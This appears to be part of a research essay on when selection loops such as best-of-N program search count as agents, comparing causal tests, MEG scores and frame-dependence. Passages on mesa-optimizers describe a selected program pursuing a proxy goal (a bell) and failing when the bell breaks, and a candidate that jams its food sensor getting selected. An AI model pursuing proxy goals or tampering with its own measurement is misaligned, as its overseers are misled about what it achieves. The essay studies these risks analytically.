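The ban on experiments is essential. A system can adapt by generalising from what it has already learned or by learning again in the new environment, and the theorem covers only the first. It assumes that the agent is told what has changed and must respond without retraining. The two-door system is not told about changes and finds them by testing its guesses again, so it can have very low regret after every rewiring and still retain no information about the doors between runs.

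It also violates the theorem's assumption that the best policy depends on how likely different states of the environment are. Successful trials in a matching copy show where the food is today, and going there is best whatever the odds were beforehand. The assumptions also exclude tasks in which a decision affects the outcome by changing the environment. Most tasks with several steps are like this, though Richens and Everitt expect that they could extend the result to them.

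So the theorem shows that a system needs a world model to the extent that it must do well without trials, not that every adaptive system needs one. Extra guesses cannot replace a model when there are no trials to test them. The system's policy must contain the model's information, but that information may be spread throughout the policy in a form an engineer would not recognise as a map, rather than held in a separate component as it is in K-Search.

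### Borrowed tools

Gregorian creatures get some of their tools from others. Every system built on a language model does this on a large scale, because the model has learned from human text and code. To measure how much this helps, the FunSearch team replaced the language model with hand-designed random changes to programs, while keeping the scoring and the evolutionary loop. After more than 50 million programs, the random version had stopped improving well short of a full solution.

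Smaller amounts of borrowed knowledge also make a difference. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve on a circle-packing problem with two prompts. It reached the best earlier result in all three runs with expert hints, such as advice to put larger circles in the centre, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt. The hints improve the generator without making the system any more responsive to consequences. People can add hints one at a time, so this step of the ladder is probably the most gradual.

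### Becoming an agent and finding one

Each of these additions makes the whole loop more capable. A loop can also produce an agent without becoming one, if it selects a candidate that is an agent. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls the selecting process a base optimizer, and calls the system it produces a mesa-optimizer if that system also searches for ways to achieve some objective. A bottle cap is not a mesa-optimizer, because it doesn't search for anything, even though its designers optimised its shape for keeping water in. Humans are the standard example of a mesa-optimizer, since natural selection produced us and we make our own plans.

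They argue that selection is more likely to produce such a system when tasks are varied, because one general procedure that works out what to do may then be easier to find than a separate fixed response for every situation.

To tell the two cases apart, one can switch off the selector and then change the environment. If the two-door system has selected the guess "left", the guess stays the same however the doors change, so any earlier adaptation came from the loop. If it has selected the program "keep opening doors until you find the food", the program still finds the food after the doors are rewired. A larger N makes such a program easier to find but does not change the loop around it.

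The distinction matters because the agent that selection finds may have a different goal from the one the selector scores. Suppose that in every copy of the layout a bell rings when the system finds food. One candidate program opens doors until it finds food, and another opens doors until the bell rings. Both succeed in every trial, so they get the same score. If the two are equally common and the selector breaks ties at random, it picks the bell program half the time. When the bell in the real layout is broken, that program leaves the food and keeps opening doors. Adding trials with a broken bell would help, but drawing more candidates would not, because it produces more of both kinds.

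AI safety researchers have recently drawn a related distinction between selective and predictive optimisation. A selective process keeps whatever has worked, as when bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic. A predictive process chooses an option based on its predicted effects, as when a chemist designs a new drug. Both can produce results that look intended, but products of selection may fail in odd ways when conditions change, because the process involved no prediction of the change.

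Critics of the distinction point out that prediction can involve selection among hypotheses, and that gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, has no obvious pool of competing candidates. Many systems also combine prediction and selection. K-Search, for example, predicts which change is worth trying, then keeps or drops it according to the result.

A world model makes the clearest difference the first time something happens. Suppose we tell two systems that somebody will swap what is behind two doors tonight, and that they will get no practice trials tomorrow. A system with a good enough model can choose the other door on its first attempt, while a purely selective system will go to the old door, however many guesses it tested the day before.

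## How the verdict depends on the system's boundary and the observer

The two-door loop adapts when the doors change, but the guess it selects does not adapt. We therefore have to say which parts belong to the system before asking whether it is an agent. The answer also depends on what an observer chooses to measure, which is why some researchers doubt that agency is an objective property.

### One loop, several boundaries

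The table compares different boundaries around the two-door system at N = 4. The middle column gives the result of the rewiring test, and the last gives MEG (maximum possible value 0.693) for finding the food.

| What counts as the system | Does it adapt to the rewiring? | MEG for finding the food |
|---|---|---|
| The generator alone | No | 0 |
| The selector, including the trials | Yes | 0.607 |
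| The selector, with the scores as its input | No | 0.607 |
| The generator and the selector | Yes | 0.459 |
| The winning guess, once fixed | No | 0.693 if the food never moves, 0 if it moves at random |
| The loop and the people who chose the score | Yes | 0.459 |

The selector alone has a higher MEG than the whole loop because the generator sometimes leaves it no choice. In one run in eight, all four guesses name the same door. In the other runs, the selector has two doors to choose from and always picks the right one, so its MEG is 7/8 × ln 2, or 0.607. The loop's MEG is lower because it also reflects the runs in which every guess was wrong.

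Whether the selector adapts depends on whether the trials count as part of it. If they do, it adapts, because rewiring the doors changes which guess it keeps. If the scores come from outside, it doesn't adapt, because it follows the same rule of keeping the guess with the highest score under either wiring.

The two measures disagree most about the guess the loop selects. Suppose that guess is "left", and the system then opens the left door in every later run. If the food stays on the left, this fixed guess gets the maximum MEG, even though it doesn't adapt to anything. MEG therefore ranks the guess above the loop that found it, while the causal test ranks it below.

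Adding the people to the system makes no difference to MEG until their wishes change. Suppose that in half the runs they want an empty door and change the score accordingly. The combined system gives them what they want 93.75% of the time but finds food only half the time. Its MEG is 0.459 for "what the people want" and zero for food. MacDermott and colleagues likewise say that an observer can fully appreciate the goal-directedness of a system that takes instructions only by including the instruction in the target.

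### Thermostats, frozen policies and their makers

Kenton and colleagues apply their test for agency to two borderline cases and find that the result depends on whether one includes the process that created the system. A thermostat, for example, passes only if its creation process is included, because its designers would probably have built it differently if they had known that the heater would cool the room.

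The second case is a policy trained by reinforcement learning that has stopped learning. If its actions start to have different effects, the policy behaves as before, although training in the changed environment would have produced a different one. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent but, in general, not the trained policy. In their view, simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

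The two-door loop resembles the training process, and its winning guess resembles the frozen policy. But some fixed policies can respond to what happens, as the program "keep opening doors until you find the food" does. Similarly, a coding agent can read a failed test and try something else while its language model's weights stay the same.

A system can look less goal-directed when its boundary leaves out the process that created it. Kenton and colleagues discuss a proposal to stop recommendation systems from pushing users towards extreme views. The system would be rewarded for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, rather than for actual clicks. In a simple diagram, it has no incentive to change users' opinions. But suppose engineers built the user model from past clicks. If people's opinions had responded differently to recommendations, the model's predictions would have been different,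 and so would the recommendations. Once the diagram includes this dependence, the system appears to influence users in a goal-directed way.

A boundary that includes the creation process can let too many systems pass the test, however. Suppose a plumber cuts a rock to fit a pipe. The rock and the plumber together pass, because the plumber would have cut a bigger rock for a wider pipe. The fixed evaluator that always prefers "left" also passes together with the person who chose it, if they chose it because the food was on the left. They would have chosen an evaluator that prefers "right" if they had been told about the rewiring in advance. A system can therefore pass without any trials when the boundary includes its designer, so the threshold at N = 2 exists only if the boundary excludes the designer.

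### Whose goal it is

*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) treats a goal as something the observer attributes to the system. The goal is part of the specification for a robot's designer, while for a biologist it may stand in for a hypothesis about an organism's evolutionary history. Different observers might attribute different norms and beliefs to the same system. On this view, the loop's goal need not have one true owner, even if the loop passes the test only because people built it to find food.

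We can still find out which goal the loop's behaviour follows by looking at cases where the score and what the people want differ. If the people come to prefer empty doors but have no access to the selector, the loop goes on finding food. If they still want food but one of the candidates jams the sensor, the loop selects that candidate. In both cases the behaviour follows the score, so we can attribute that target to the loop while recognising that people put it there.

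This method fails when the score and the people's wishes always agree. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in a game where a human and a robot share one utility. Their algorithm groups decisions by the utilities they serve, so it assigns all the decisions to a single agent, which Kenton and colleagues regard as a mistake. If we put the designers' choice of score and the loop's choice of door in one diagram, with food as the utility of both, the algorithm would probably assign both choices to one agent too. This limitation matters because people usually build selectors to get what they want.

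Delegation is a less drastic option than merging the two or giving the goal entirely to one of them. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) distinguishes autonomous agency from delegated agency, in which behaviour must remain answerable to a mandate. An assistant who buys train tickets for an employer is still the one pursuing the goal, even though the goal is the employer's. The two-door loop could have a borrowed goal in this sense. But the paper also claims that the unit of agency is an episode of behaviour, not an isolated action, and the loop would fit that claim less well because a one-shot filter acts only once.

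### Variables, mechanisms and targets

After drawing the boundary, the observer still has to choose a model. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a thermometer. A designer draws a blueprint, the blueprint determines how the thermometer is built, and the thermometer gives a correct or incorrect reading. Three modellers include different variables:

| Variables in the model | Labelled as a decision | Labelled as a utility |
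|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

These descriptions are compatible. Somebody chose the blueprint to get a certain kind of thermometer, and did so for the sake of correct readings. There is also an agent under all three models.

Whether the two-door system contains an agent can depend on which variables the diagram includes. If the diagram leaves out the trials, the output's mechanism responds to the wiring, and the algorithms find a decision. If it includes every guess and score, the output follows the fixed rule "keep the highest score", and the algorithms find no decision. The mouse's decision could be removed in the same way, by including its memories of earlier runs and its rule for learning from them. Perhaps every adaptive system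 follows a fixed rule when described in enough detail. So the detailed diagram is a poor reason to deny that the loop adapts, unless one is also willing to deny that the mouse does.

MacDermott and colleagues raise the related objection that the causal test never defines what makes a variable a mechanism. They show that essentially the same model of a mouse can be drawn with or without mechanism variables, and that the algorithm finds an agent only in the version that has them. The same problem arises if we add a switch that reverses the wiring of the doors and their copies. If we model the switch as a mechanism, the loop adapts its policy when somebody flips it, but if we model it as an ordinary variable, the loop has one policy that covers both positions.

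Kenton and colleagues offer some guidance. They describe a mechanism change as one that applies across repeated runs, so that the system can learn about it. This works well for the mouse, but less well for a switch that somebody flips before each run and the trials detect immediately. MEG avoids the difficulty because it does not need mechanism variables. The loop's MEG score for finding food is 0.459 however we label the switch.

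MEG depends instead on the choice of target. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions if the range of allowed utilities is flexible enough. A device that always opens the left door scores zero for finding food that moves at random, but 0.693 for opening the left door. Our fixed evaluator, which opens the left door 93.75% of the time at N = 4, scores 0.459 for opening it, the same score the outcome-based system gets for finding food.

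To avoid such trivial goals, an observer can choose targets that exclude the system's own actions. MacDermott and colleagues think, for example, that measuring how directed a language model is towards the text it outputs would not be very informative. But excluding the target that the system pursues can make the score misleadingly low. The score also depends on the level of detail. When we treat the selector as choosing one of four guesses instead of one of two doors, its MEG rises from 0.607 to 0.678, assuming that it breaks ties at random.

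### The case for frame-dependence

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, by David Abel and colleagues, defines an agent as a system that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. The paper argues that whether a system meets each condition depends on a choice the observer makes, and it calls the four choices together a reference frame.

- **Boundary:** A person holding a stick may count as one system or as a person plus a tool. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) explains that in reinforcement learning the optimal value of an action generally changes with the boundary. In the earlier example where the system sometimes slips, choosing the right door leads to food 80% of the time. If the boundary includes the slip, so that the action is the door the system actually opens, the right action always leads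 to food.
- **Source of action:** A wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it is not the source of its own movement, while a bird flapping its wings is. The causal test can identify such sources, but only relative to a choice of variables.
- **Goal:** One can describe a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees as having exactly that goal. An observer needs some further principle to exclude goals of this kind, such as how useful they are for explaining behaviour.
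- **Adaptation:** A policy may give different outputs for different inputs but never change as a policy. Whether it adapts depends on which changes count, as with the selector in the first table.

Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too strong, because many frames can be ruled out even if several good ones remain. Kenton and colleagues list several requirements for a good set of variables. For instance, it must be clear how to measure and change each variable, and no value of one may logically exclude a value of another. A frame can also be rejected because it predicts badly. When Jørgensen and colleagues simulated a country with randomly chosen dictators, treating the country as one agent gave poor predictions.

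A biologist could also object that some boundaries do not depend on an observer. A bacterium, for example, builds and maintains the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. Frame-dependence may therefore be a bigger problem for artefacts such as the two-door system, in which nothing maintains a boundary. The objection has limits, because when a person picks up a stick, an observer can still choose whether to count the stick as part of the system.

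*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) raises a similar concern about observers, noting that many approaches, including the causal test, model agents from outside and that their results may vary with the level of agency the observer assumes. Discussions of morality and free will typically assume the highest of the paper's levels. The two-door system could therefore count as an agent for someone studying simple adaptation but not for someone studying responsibility, even if they agree on how it works.

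### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They argue that a score describes how well a system fits the model an observer uses, rather than an underlying property of the system.

One argument is that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse that runs to some cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Similarly, the two-door system might be seeking food, food that weighs more than a gram, or whatever its designer calls food. If all the food it ever encounters fits all three descriptions, we cannot tell from its behaviour which is right.

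Further experiments, such as offering smaller pieces of food, can rule out some of these goals. No finite set of experiments can rule out every alternative, so the argument is right that behaviour does not reveal one exact goal. But this does not change the causal verdict, because from N = 2 onwards the system's output depends on the food's location, however we describe the food.

Another argument is that part of a goal may lie outside the system. A mouse can learn to find cheese while being aware only that it is looking for something yellow. An observer who looked only inside the mouse might then find "yellow" but not cheese. The two-door selector is an extreme case, because it needs to represent only a score, and the trials link that score to food. This is a good reason to study a system together with its surroundings, but it doesn't make the goal a matter of opinion, because the link between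 yellow things and cheese is a fact about the mouse's world.

In a small experiment, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that goals are not directly encoded in weights, partly because different weights can implement the same goal. The result is evidence against identifying goals from weights, but it has little bearing on behavioural tests, which could compare how well each network does on the two tasks.

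Rajcic and Søgaard suggest watching systems in realistic simulations and looking for features such as persistence without first assuming a goal. The slip test for the two-door system is similar, because we can count how often the system recovers without deciding what its goal is. But the observer still has to choose which disturbances to simulate. Rajcic and Søgaard also accept that existing measures can be useful in suitable settings if researchers state their assumptions. On that reading, they are closer to MacDermott and colleagues than they first appear, because MacDermott and colleagues already describe MEG as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides.

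### Thresholds and degrees within a frame

An answer can depend on a frame and still be exact. A passenger sitting on a train moves at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the ground and is at rest relative to the seat, and both statements are true. The comparison with agency is imperfect, since physics has exact rules for converting speeds between frames. Abel and colleagues say they have not yet mathematically defined an agent's reference frame, and they leave open how to choose one.

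Suppose we draw the boundary of the two-door system around the generator and the selector, leave the individual trials out of the diagram, treat the wiring as a mechanism, and take food as the target. The causal test then has a sharp threshold, which the system crosses as soon as there is any selection, while MEG rises smoothly from zero. The threshold and continuum accounts therefore both have something exact to describe. If we instead draw the boundary around the winning guess, the threshold disappears, and MEG no longer depends on how many guesses it took to find that guess.

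Frame-dependence does not favour the continuum account, because disagreement between frames is different from partial agency within one. Three of the six rows in the first table have a "yes", but this does not make the system half an agent, since adding another row would change the fraction without changing the system. Abel and colleagues use a yes-or-no definition inside each frame, though they allow that someone could develop a graded one.

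Frame-dependence counts against claiming that the system becomes an agent at N = 2, or has a goal-directedness of 0.459, without specifying a frame. But it does not make the underlying facts depend on the observer. Observers who draw the boundary differently should still agree that the system at N = 4 usually finds the food if the rewiring comes before its trials, and usually misses it if it comes afterwards.

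The purpose of a test can often settle which boundary to use. Suppose a company runs a best-of-N search for a program and then deploys only the winner. It should test how that program behaves when conditions change, because the selector can no longer replace it. If the search keeps running after deployment and swaps in a new program whenever one scores higher, a test of the current program alone would miss most of the adaptation.
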